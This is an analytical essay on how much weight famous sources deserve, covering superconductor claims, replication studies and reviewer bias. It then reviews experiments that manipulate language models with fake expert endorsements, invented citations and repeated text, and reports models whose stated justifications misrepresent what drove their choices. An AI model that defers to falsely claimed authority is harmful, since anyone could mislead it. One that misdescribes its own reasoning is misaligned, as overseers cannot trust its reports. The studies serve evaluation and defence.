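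Another sample showed a sharp drop in resistance at 172 K. The team could not reproduce the drop despite repeated attempts, and reported it as unresolved instead of claiming a higher record. A chatbot should also describe results that haven't been reproduced as unresolved.

Press coverage made the support for the record look broader than it was. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, wrote that analysis at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source had confirmed the material's powers. The article also quoted Hua Zhou, an Argonne physicist, who called the work "a major step". But the X-ray analysis covered the crystal's structure, not its resistance, and Zhou is one of the paper's authors, so Argonne's name shouldn't count as confirmation by a second laboratory.

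The Houston team deserves some trust because it has a track record in this field. In 1987, Ching-Wu Chu, one of its leaders, helped discover the first superconductor that works in liquid nitrogen. The new record is also a modest step from a well-understood starting point. It is very probably right, though less certain than the 133 K record, which other groups have reproduced many times.

The highest critical temperature claimed at high pressure is now 298 K, or 25 °C. Song and colleagues, most of them at Jilin University, reported in 2025 that a hydride of lanthanum and scandium superconducts at this temperature under about 260 gigapascals. They based the claim on thirteen experimental runs. In two of the samples, the resistance fell to zero within the limits of measurement, and in several, a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature. The team also checked that all four electrodes were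 still conducting, to rule out a false zero, which Hirsch had suggested could occur. The samples were too small for the team to measure the Meissner effect directly.

In *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* (Dumé, 2025), Sven Friedemann, a University of Bristol physicist who was not involved in the work, called it "an important step forward". He thought the data strongly suggested superconductivity but left some doubt about which compound was responsible. *Ternary superhydrides under pressure of Anderson's theorem* reports a separate experiment in which the resistance of a different lanthanum-scandium hydride dropped near 274 K, which may or may not be due to superconductivity.

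It would be a mistake to dismiss the Jilin result because Dias's claims collapsed. Theorists had predicted a critical temperature of 296 K for this compound at 250 gigapascals, so a 20% prior is reasonable. Even the likelihood ratio of 15 that CSH deserved in 2020 raises this to 79%. Other specialists have been slower to accept the claim. In 2026 both Deng and colleagues and Irving still listed lanthanum hydride, at up to 260 K, as the warmest superconductor. A chatbot asked in December 2026 whether room-temperature superconductors exist could answer:

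> No one has demonstrated room-temperature superconductivity at normal pressure, where the record is 151 K (−122 °C), which a Houston team reported in 2026. A Chinese team reported superconductivity at 25 °C in 2025, but at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. That result is probably right, though it still needs independent confirmation and a direct magnetic test. Earlier claims from the University of Rochester don't count, because *Nature* retracted them and investigators found fabricated data.

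## Studies of whether prestige predicts reliable science

The earlier superconductor example assumed that a famous laboratory reports a tenth as many false results as an unknown one, which made its name worth 10 decibans. If that is right, and half of the positive findings from ordinary sources replicate, then about 91% of those from famous sources should replicate, as long as both groups study equally plausible claims. Researchers who have looked for such a gap have found a much smaller one or none, and sometimes one in the opposite direction.

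Most of these studies compared journals instead of laboratories, because journals are easier to rank. The usual ranking is by impact factor, which is based loosely on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Impact factor is a crude measure, but it matches how prestigious scientists consider journals to be.

### Journal rank and the quality of methods

In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Brembs (2018) reviewed studies comparing the methods used in higher- and lower-ranked journals. In structural biology, researchers had scored computer models of molecules by how far they departed from known distances between atoms. The models in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and two other leading journals were significantly worse than average, even after the scoring allowed for the difficulty of the work. Among 81 studies linking particular genes to psychiatric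 traits, those in higher-ranked journals had smaller samples and overstated the effects more. In a survey of 2,671 reports of animal experiments, those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to mention assigning animals to groups at random.

Other comparisons found no difference or favoured the prestigious journals. In an analysis of 650 neuroscience studies, journal rank was unrelated to statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Of four studies in medicine, two found that higher-ranked journals met more of the criteria for good evidence, and two found no link. Higher-ranked biomedical journals also published fewer duplicated images, a common sign of error or fraud.

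Brembs considers the existence of scholarly journals a major threat to publicly funded science, so he is not a neutral reviewer. His title is also harsher than his most cautious conclusion, that reliability doesn't depend on where a result appears. His indicators are indirect. A team may have randomised its animals without saying so, and spreadsheet errors in gene names may be more common in top journals only because those journals publish longer lists of genes. But if a top journal's name were worth 10 decibans, these studies should have shown a clear advantage in at least one field, and Brembs found no field in which the top journals published the soundest experiments.

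One reason may be that editors at top journals want striking results, and the most striking of many estimates is often too large. *Deep impact*, an earlier review, describes the usual pattern, in which a high-ranking journal publishes the first report of an effect and lower-ranked journals then publish replication attempts that find a much weaker effect or none.

The results in a top journal can also be suspiciously consistent. Suppose an article describes five experiments, each with a 60% chance of detecting a real effect. All five will succeed only about 8% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the researchers left out some failures or adjusted their analyses. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* applied this kind of test to 18 articles and found that 15 had less than a 10% chance of achieving the success they reported. The test doesn't show that the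 15 articles' conclusions are false, and it can't show that *Science* is worse than less prestigious journals unless they are tested the same way.

### Retractions and scrutiny

Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who each edited a microbiology journal, calculated a "retraction index" for 17 journals with impact factors from 2 to 53 by dividing the number of articles each journal had retracted by the number it had published. For articles from 2001 to 2010, the index rose strongly with impact factor, according to *Retracted science and retracted index* (2011), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors.

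More people read papers in prestigious journals and try to build on them, so a higher retraction rate doesn't necessarily mean that these journals publish more bad science. Ranga Dias's first superconductor paper attracted determined critics partly because it was famous. An equally bad paper in an obscure journal might never have been retracted. Times Higher Education's *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions* reports that Fang and Casadevall attributed part of the correlation between prestige and retractions to this greater scrutiny.

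Brembs thinks scrutiny explains little of the link between journal rank and retractions. He argues that if extra readers caused the retractions, they should also produce extra citations, and citing a paper is far easier than forcing a retraction. But journal rank accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in retractions and only about 20% of the variation in citations. This test isn't convincing, because a retraction usually requires somebody to care enough about a result to check it and then pursue a complaint, and fame could affect that much more than it affects citations.

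Even without this problem, retractions would be weak evidence about the typical paper, because only about one article in 2,000 is retracted. A famous journal with ten times that rate would still retract only one in 200, while far larger shares of published findings fail to replicate.

### What happens when other people repeat the work

Replication projects can avoid the scrutiny problem by choosing papers themselves rather than leaving the choice to critics. *Pandora's Box* compares three of these projects. In psychology, 39% of the replications produced significant findings, compared with 61% for 18 economics studies and 62% for 21 studies published in *Nature* and *Science*.

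The odds that a study replicated were about 2.5 times as high (4 decibans) for the two famous journals as for the psychology journals, but no higher than for the economics journals. Only 21 studies from the famous journals were tested, so their true replication rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The comparison also mixes fields and methods, and the psychology and economics papers came from leading journals too. Specialists were good at predicting which studies would replicate, so the papers contained useful clues besides the journal's name. Other researchers apparently made little use of those clues, since they cited the papers that failed to replicate more often than the ones that succeeded.

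*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) describes a much larger project, which DARPA funded as part of a programme to estimate how much confidence published research deserves. Researchers tried to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals. The replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They succeeded for 49% of the papers, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

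The team drew papers at random, which reduced the influence of fame on which papers it tested, although it could only complete replications that were practical. All the journals were well known, so the project provides limited evidence about rank, but its results suggest a baseline of roughly even odds that a positive finding in a respected social science journal will replicate. That baseline depends partly on how success is defined, since 13 definitions gave rates from 29% to 75%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) add in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to determine whether a particular finding is real.

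Researchers have studied university prestige less than journal prestige. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* covers papers from 1959 to 2011 on how fruit flies fight infection. Later work had confirmed 61% of the claims and contradicted 7%, while about a quarter had no published test. Claims from higher-ranked universities were more likely to be contradicted. Claims in the most prestigious journals showed a similar pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis, which considered several factors together.

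Differences in scrutiny could also explain this result. The analysis counted untested claims together with confirmed ones, so universities whose work attracted little attention may have looked more reliable than they were. One of the paper's reviewers objected to this. When the authors excluded the untested claims, the link with journals shrank a great deal and the link with universities shrank less.

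In psychology, a study that estimated how likely papers were to replicate found that the estimates were unrelated to the prestige of the authors' university or to how often the paper had been cited (Medical Xpress, 2023). Papers had higher estimates when their authors had published more and had more influential work. This fits Goldman's view that a track record is better evidence than an affiliation, though the estimates are predictions, not results of new experiments. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues found in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* that the wording of the original paper helped predict the outcome of 299 replications, even after they accounted for the paper's authors and design.

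For published claims, a bonus of 0 to 4 decibans for a famous name fits the evidence better than a bonus of 10. With a bonus of 4, the famous laboratory's report would raise the probability that the superconductor is real to 20% instead of 50%.

A prestigious name might deserve more weight than this for two reasons. First, famous journals may choose bolder claims, which start with lower odds of being true. If their claims start with half the odds and still replicate equally often, the evidence behind them must be twice as strong. Second, nearly all these comparisons are between peer-reviewed papers in established journals, so they don't measure the gap in reliability between *Nature* and viXra, which could easily exceed 10 decibans.

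### How names sway reviewers

Readers also treat a journal's approval as a check on the authors, but that check is weaker if the reviewers were impressed by the same names.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see who had written each paper and where the authors worked. Nearly all of the 500 papers received reviews from two members of each group. The team used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and tested whether names predicted the other group's verdicts after controlling for that measure.

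When reviewers could see names, a top university multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.58, a famous author by 1.63, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A top university helped a paper as much as an increase in quality of more than half a standard deviation. The average score was about the same whether or not reviewers saw names, so seeing names changed which papers they favoured without making them more generous overall.

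These figures may overstate the bias. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated only weakly (0.38), so the scores are a noisy measure of quality. If papers from top companies are better in ways that the blinded reviewers missed, the analysis will count some of that quality as bias. Reviewers who saw names were also more likely to bid to review papers from top institutions.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided both problems by using a single manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal sent out 3,299 invitations to review it and received 534 reports. For the main comparison, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name:

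| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Replacing Inoua's name with Smith's multiplied the odds of avoiding a rejection by about 6.5 (8 decibans), although these are odds of a reviewer's approval, not of the paper being right. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings for how well the data supported the conclusions, even though every reviewer had the full paper and the same data.

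A reviewer's job is to report what the manuscript shows, even if Nobel laureates write better papers on average and it is reasonable to expect more from Smith. If the name has already influenced that report, a reader who treats "a Nobel laureate wrote it" and "it passed peer review" as separate pieces of evidence counts the name twice. A chatbot can make the same mistake when a claim comes from a peer-reviewed NASA paper.

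The size of the effect varies a lot, and Huber's experiment used only one paper and one laureate. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 1,498 economics papers, in which authors at the very top and bottom institutions did about as well whether or not reviewers knew who they were. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* reports a study in which readers rated the same research abstracts with different countries attached. Attributing an abstract to a rich country instead of a poor one raised its rating for strength of evidence by 1.35 points out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

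In a much-cited 1982 experiment, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published articles by researchers at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised only three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. Peters and Ceci resubmitted no articles under the original names for comparison, so some of the rejections may reflect only disagreement among reviewers. When a leading AI conference sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, the results suggested that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had accepted.

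### What press offices add

A claim can also change between the journal and the public. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article. An article might report that people who drink wine have higher rates of cancer, and the press release might say that wine causes cancer.

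| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the hype that journalists are often blamed for was already in the press releases that universities sent them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve these releases. The 2014 study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to reporters. It also included no lesser-known universities, so it can't show whether prestigious ones exaggerate more or less than others.

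Exaggeration in press releases didn't clearly bring more coverage. Newspapers covered 57% of the releases that overstated a causal claim and 50% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Caveats didn't seem to discourage journalists either.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the comparison with releases from 2014 and 2015. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of releases that overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study was widely publicized. The samples were so small that the drop could be due to chance, and news stories still tended to exaggerate when the releases did.

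The claim in a user's question to a chatbot may be stronger than the one the reviewers read. For example, a user may write that "a Russell Group university has shown that wine causes cancer" when the paper is sound but reports only a correlation. The university's name and the journal's approval then support the correlation, and the chatbot should give the causal claim a separate, lower probability.

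### Surprising claims that have already made the news

People mostly ask chatbots about publicised claims. Even if prestige predicts quality on average, it may not predict which publicised, surprising claims are true, because a famous name helps a claim get publicity.

Suppose famous and unknown laboratories each make 1,000 surprising claims, of which 30% are true for the famous laboratories and 10% for the unknown ones. Reporters cover half of the famous laboratories' claims without checking them. They cover an unknown laboratory's claim only if an outside expert vouches for it, which happens for 40% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Readers then see 500 claims from famous laboratories, 30% of them true, and 85 from unknown laboratories, 47% of them true. Among the claims readers see, those from famous laboratories are less likely to be true, even though the reverse holds among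 all the claims made. Different habits of coverage could preserve the famous laboratories' advantage, so only data can show whether prestige predicts reliability in the claims that reach readers.

A study that could settle the question would start with every surprising claim that press offices or newspapers publicised over some period, before anyone knew which were right. Specialists who couldn't see the source would estimate how plausible each claim was. Independent teams would test a random sample, so that claims from famous sources didn't receive extra scrutiny. The analysts would then compare famous and unknown sources at the same level of plausibility. If one in ten of the unknown sources' claims were true, detecting a 4-deciban advantage for the famous ones would take about 150 claims from each group. That is nearly twice as many papers as the DARPA project tested.

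None of the studies above has this design. The closest is *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, which checked studies that newspapers had covered, mostly on links between diseases and risk factors, against later meta-analyses. The meta-analyses confirmed 49% of the studies overall, but only 34% of first reports, compared with 56% of follow-up studies. Newspapers preferred first reports and never covered one with a null result.

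The difference between first reports and follow-ups is about 4 decibans, as large as the advantage for *Nature* and *Science* in the comparison most favourable to them. A chatbot can usually find out whether a result is a first report or a follow-up. But the first reports and follow-ups were medical studies, and the replication projects covered medicine, biology and the social sciences. Nobody has yet measured how well a famous name predicts reliability for claims like the EmDrive or a new superconductor.

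## Experiments on how language models respond to named sources

Studies of published papers suggest that a famous name should add at most a few decibans of evidence for a claim. Researchers can measure how much weight a language model gives to names with a label swap, in which they show the model the same text twice and change only who is said to have produced it. The source label is the text that tells the model who made a claim or how reliable that party is. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when only the source label changes.

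When two reports conflict and nothing else separates them, a model should side with the better source, so its answer should change when the source labels are swapped. A changed answer is a bad sign when the text itself settles the question, or when the label has no bearing on which report is more likely to be right.

### A physician's wrong answer

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each model saw nine versions of every question. One was the question alone, and the other eight added a single line in which someone endorsed an answer without giving a reason. The endorser had one of four ranks, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician, and endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one.

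The pattern is clearest for a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It got 54% right without help, and the endorsements changed that as follows:

| Endorser | Accuracy after a right endorsement (points) | Accuracy after a wrong endorsement (points) | Entropy after a wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | +0.13 |
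| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −0.26 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to about 19%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers, also fell, which means it became more confident on average. That average includes the questions the model still got right, but with about four in five answers wrong, much of the added confidence must have gone to errors.

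Mammen and colleagues treat this as a vulnerability, and it would be one for a hospital whose software anybody could mislead by claiming to be a physician. It is less clear that the model should have ignored physicians' answers. Its accuracy rose 38 points when the physician's answer was right and fell 36 points when it was wrong, so it would benefit overall if physicians were right more than 48% of the time. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 70% unaided, so wrong answers could lower its accuracy more, and physicians would need to be right 57% of the time. Real physicians may well be right that often on questions written for medical exams.

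The differences between neighbouring ranks are harder to defend. A chief resident is a qualified doctor who has probably taken such exams more recently than the physician has, yet the physician's wrong answer lowered the model's score almost four times as much as the chief resident's. The model also did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody endorsed any answer, as if the student's support counted against it. Two of Google's Gemma models also lost 8 or 9 points in that condition.

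The pattern also has exceptions. On law questions, a third-year student's wrong answer lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 25 points, while a law clerk's lowered it by only 22. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 26% of the MedQA questions right unaided, about what guessing would give, and did 22 points better after a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer. The extra line may simply have helped it respond in the expected format. Models of this kind normally write out their reasoning before answering, but the team read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models reason first. The experiment therefore can't support the team's conclusion that reasoning does little to protect a model from a misleading expert.

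In a second experiment, the team looked for the effect of rank inside the models. They collected correct answers written in the style of a professor or a school pupil, without saying who had written them. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read the two sets, and took the average difference as a direction representing expert style. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting this direction moved the model's accuracy back towards its level without the endorsement. If that result holds up, an expert's title and an expert's prose affect these models partly through the same internal mechanism, so a press release in confident technical language could have some of the effect of a famous name.

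### One citation, or ten papers to choose from

Scientific claims come with a citation more often than with a physician's endorsement. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how citations affect the responses of seven models. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts based on true and false claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears with and without a citation. For both true and false claims, half the citations refer to real publications and half are invented. Each invented citation names a venue from one of four tiers of prestige. A separate model judged whether each response was factually wrong.

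An invented paper in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. Within each model, error rates for the four tiers of journal prestige differed by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model.

Having a citation at all mattered much more. An invented citation on a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3 points in DeepSeek V3.2, 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 in GPT 5.4 mini and 22 in Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven. On false claims, an invented citation reduced errors in Llama, Claude and GPT, by up to 14 points, but errors rose on both kinds of claim in the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. Khurana and colleagues describe the higher error rates on true claims as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. However, a model that deferred to citations would accept more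 of the claims that came with one, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama, Claude and GPT seem instead to have become more suspicious of any claim with a citation attached.

Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because half the citations were deliberately taken from the wrong field. A legal claim might cite a medical journal, for example. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and 36% of those with a citation from another field. The judging model couldn't check whether a cited paper existed, so it may have scored some justified objections to a fake citation as denials of a true fact. The problem is worst for general knowledge claims, where the error rate on true claims with invented citations reached 78%. Even the "real" citations for these claims were borrowed from other fields, because the claims were based on Wikipedia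 and had no citations of their own.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion about venues. They asked models to recommend one of ten computer science papers in answer to a research question. Each paper came with its abstract, venue, citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices (an h-index summarises how often other papers cite an author's work). In a pilot with three small models, the team gave all ten papers the same title and abstract, so that only these details differed, and estimated how much each one affected the choice:

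| Detail | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 35% |
| Typical author's h-index | 29% |
| Most-cited author's h-index | 19% |
| Citations | 14% |
| Affiliation | 3% |

Both studies found that venue had a small effect, so they disagree less than their summaries suggest. In the pilot, venue had the largest of several small effects. The pilot's weights show how the total effect divides among the five details, but not how large it is. By the usual measure of fit for such models, the five details together accounted for only about 3% of what determined the choice. The coefficients imply that an increase of one standard deviation in a venue's prestige raised the odds of a recommendation by about 24%, or roughly 1 deciban. In AuthorityBench, the widest gap between tiers was 3.7 points, which is also less than 1 deciban if the error rate is around 30%.

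The difference in tasks probably explains the rest. Someone judging whether a single claim is true can draw on what they know about the subject, so the venue adds little, while someone choosing among ten papers with identical abstracts can only compare other details, such as the venue. Prestige is also more relevant to a recommendation than to a judgment of truth, since a researcher who asks for the best paper may well prefer one that a selective conference accepted.

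Affiliations hardly mattered in the pilot, although they are the detail most like the "NASA" in a headline about the EmDrive. But in the computer science conference experiment, affiliation with a top university raised the odds of a favourable score from human reviewers by more than half. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that models respond less to affiliations because most are rare on the web, while conference names often appear there next to judgements of quality. This explanation would not apply to NASA, which is written about very widely. The researchers also cite another audit in which affiliations did influence models' peer reviews, so their result may be specific to recommending papers in computer science.

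In the main experiment, the team restored each paper's own abstract and tested eight models. Swapping the details of prestigious and obscure papers changed 39% of the recommendations, ranging from 22% for GPT-5.4 to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes must be due to chance because the models ran with their normal random settings, but the team never measured how often an identical prompt produced a different choice. Only 41% of the changes were towards a paper with more prestigious details.

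Chance can't explain everything, however. The top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52% of the recommendations with their own details, but only 32% after the exchange. The lowest-tier papers made up 20% of the candidates, and their share of the recommendations rose from 12% to 20%. After the exchange, the models recommended both tiers roughly in proportion to their numbers. One would expect this if the content of the top papers and their prestige had originally contributed about equally.

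In another condition, the team gave middling papers inflated details, such as famous venues and authors with very high h-indices. The models chose one of the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. The 39% figure is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could promote a weak paper by inflating such details.

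### What models say about prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also had each model justify its recommendation in two or three sentences, so they could compare the stated reasons with the recommendations. They tried two instructions against using prestige. The milder one was to ignore authors' fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The stronger one was to ignore venues as well and judge only by the abstract.

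| Instruction | Justifications that mention authority | Recommendations that change when the details change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The team calls the difference between the two columns a "say-do gap". The strong instruction removed about three quarters of the mentions of authority but less than a third of the changes in recommendations. Someone who checked only the justifications would think the instruction had nearly solved the problem. Comparing models shows the same mismatch. GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in 8% of its justifications and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18%, though their recommendations changed about equally often.

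The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. No instruction can remove changes that come from random sampling, so the second column could not have fallen to zero. The search for authority language also counted words such as "recent" and "impactful", which may refer to a paper's content. But venue had the largest influence in the pilot, and fewer than 3% of the authority mentions referred to a venue, which supports the team's interpretation.

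The mild instruction also seemed to backfire in the three most capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Taken together, their rate of changes rose by 3.9 points, although the rise was not statistically significant for any single model. The instruction may have pushed the models towards relying on the prestige of venues, the only kind it didn't mention. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot to ignore NASA's reputation could leave it relying on the journal's.

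### The same post twice

*Whose Facts Win?* tests what a model does when two sources contradict each other, which exam questions and recommendations don't show. It uses 13 downloadable models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and things, so the models couldn't know the answers. One table might give a fictional person's profession as nurse and another as teacher. The researchers first measured how likely the model was to choose each answer without source labels. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

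All 13 models gave more weight to a table with any source than to one marked "No source available". They generally ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users behind them. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but an academic title made little difference.

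This ranking no longer held when the less trusted source appeared twice. The researchers showed the models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from the same social media user. The second copy moved the probabilities by 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models now favoured the user's version. A model that started undecided would move from 50% to 80%, a shift of 6 decibans, even though the second copy added no evidence.

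The effect came from repeated text, not the number of people who agreed. Two users posting one table each moved the probabilities by 34 points, hardly more than one user posting twice. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models again favored the government. A chatbot that retrieves ten rewrites of one story about a warp bubble is in the same position as a model that sees the same table repeatedly.

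Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, using an unchanged copy of it as a teacher. The teacher saw a pair of conflicting tables, and the model being trained saw the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated. The researchers trained it to match the teacher's probabilities. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media users.

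The retrained model, when also instructed to consider the sources, was far less sensitive to repetition. Repeating an unattributed table shifted the balance against a government source by less than 10 points, down from 46 originally. The model also kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source over no source. The method copies the original preferences from the teacher, so it does not establish that they were right.

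This training could also lead the model to disregard real replications. In the training examples, a repeated table never contained new information, so they didn't teach the model when agreement counts as evidence. If a second laboratory independently measures the same critical temperature in a new superconductor, its table of results will look much like the first laboratory's, and the model might disregard it as a repeat.

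The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between facts from those sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction. In 38, the model significantly favoured one source when asked directly and the other when choosing between facts. Asking a chatbot how much it trusts NASA is therefore an unreliable way to find out how much weight it gives to NASA's claims.

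### Real newspapers and journals

Invented sources make an experiment easier to control, but they lack a reputation, which is what matters most about NASA. Khan et al. (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six providers with sources that included real ones. The models recommended news stories, selected research papers and chose between shopping sites. Several strongly and predictably preferred particular sources. These preferences could outweigh the content, and they persisted when the researchers told the models to avoid them. When models recommended more left-leaning news, for example, they did so because they trusted certain outlets more, not because of the stories' content.

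The preferences also varied with the type of model, the task, and the way the prompt described the source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* takes no position on whether these preferences are desirable. A preference for *Reuters* over an unknown website could protect a user from a lot of unreliable information.

*Brand-as-Memory* measures such a preference on a continuous scale. The researchers made images of news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked a model that reads images whether this was a credible news source. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of a "yes" were highest for *The New York Times* and lowest for the *National Enquirer*, a difference of about 47 decibans. The model's ranking of the eight outlets was close to a professional rating service's, except that it placed the *Daily Mail* higher.

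Those 47 decibans are far more than the few that a famous name deserves, but the question was about the source, not the story, so the name should have dominated the answer. In a second, more worrying test, the researchers wrote two versions of the same articles, one with named sources and one with the marks of unreliable reporting. The outlet's name still had about 1.8 times as much influence as the difference in the writing. Across the seven models tested, only the outlet's name, logo or web address could outweigh the content in this way, not a named author or an authority quoted in the text.

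### Knowing which source is better and using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether a model can tell which source is more reliable and whether it acts on that. They wrote 500 scenarios in which fictional observers report conflicting facts, such as where an object is or who has custody of it. In the main test, one observer had been right in seven of eight past reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each of 13 models which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

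Reports from the weaker observer have a likelihood ratio of 1, and reports from the better one have a ratio of 7. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, the better observer's version has a probability of 87.5%. A model should therefore always side with the better observer, and swapping the records should reverse every choice, an effect of 100 points. A model that ignores the records would be right only half the time. Eight past reports are a small sample, but allowing for that changes only the probability, not which observer to side with.

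The table gives results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios for the seven models that were best at identifying the better record, leaving out one of several similar Qwen models. The third column shows the effect of whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one. The last column shows the size of the effect, regardless of direction, of the order of the reports in the prompt.

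| Model | Identified the better record | Exchanging records (points) | Separate observations (points) | Order in the prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 4 | 5 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

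All seven models could identify the more reliable observer almost every time. GPT-6 Sol always acted on that knowledge, but Qwen3.8-27B never did. A similar model, Qwen3.5-27B, was just as unresponsive in the scenarios where it had correctly identified the better observer in both arrangements, so a failure to recognize the better observer doesn't explain its choices. The order of the reports shifted that model's choices by 44 points, even though the order had no bearing on which report was true.

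Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-27B picked the better of two unequal records 99% of the time but reproduced both scores exactly only 55% of the time. When the two records were equal, it never identified them as equal. A model like this could correctly tell a user that one laboratory is more reliable than another but be unable to give a useful estimate of how much more reliable it is.

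The table also shows that a model can handle one kind of evidence well and another badly. GPT-5.4's choices barely changed with track records but changed a lot when reports had separate origins. Separate origins moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 1 point here, but by 42 points in a different test, where two speakers either shared one observation or had one each. The effect of a cue depends on what else is in the scenario, so a single score for "trust in sources" would be misleading.

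That second test also helps explain the results with repeated tables. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed 2% of choices, and having another speaker pass on the same report changed 6%. Giving the second speaker a separate observation changed 59%. This is close to how agreement should count under Goldman's argument. However, the scenarios included the source of each report, while the models that were misled by repeated tables saw only the same figures twice. Search results also rarely show which news story copied which.

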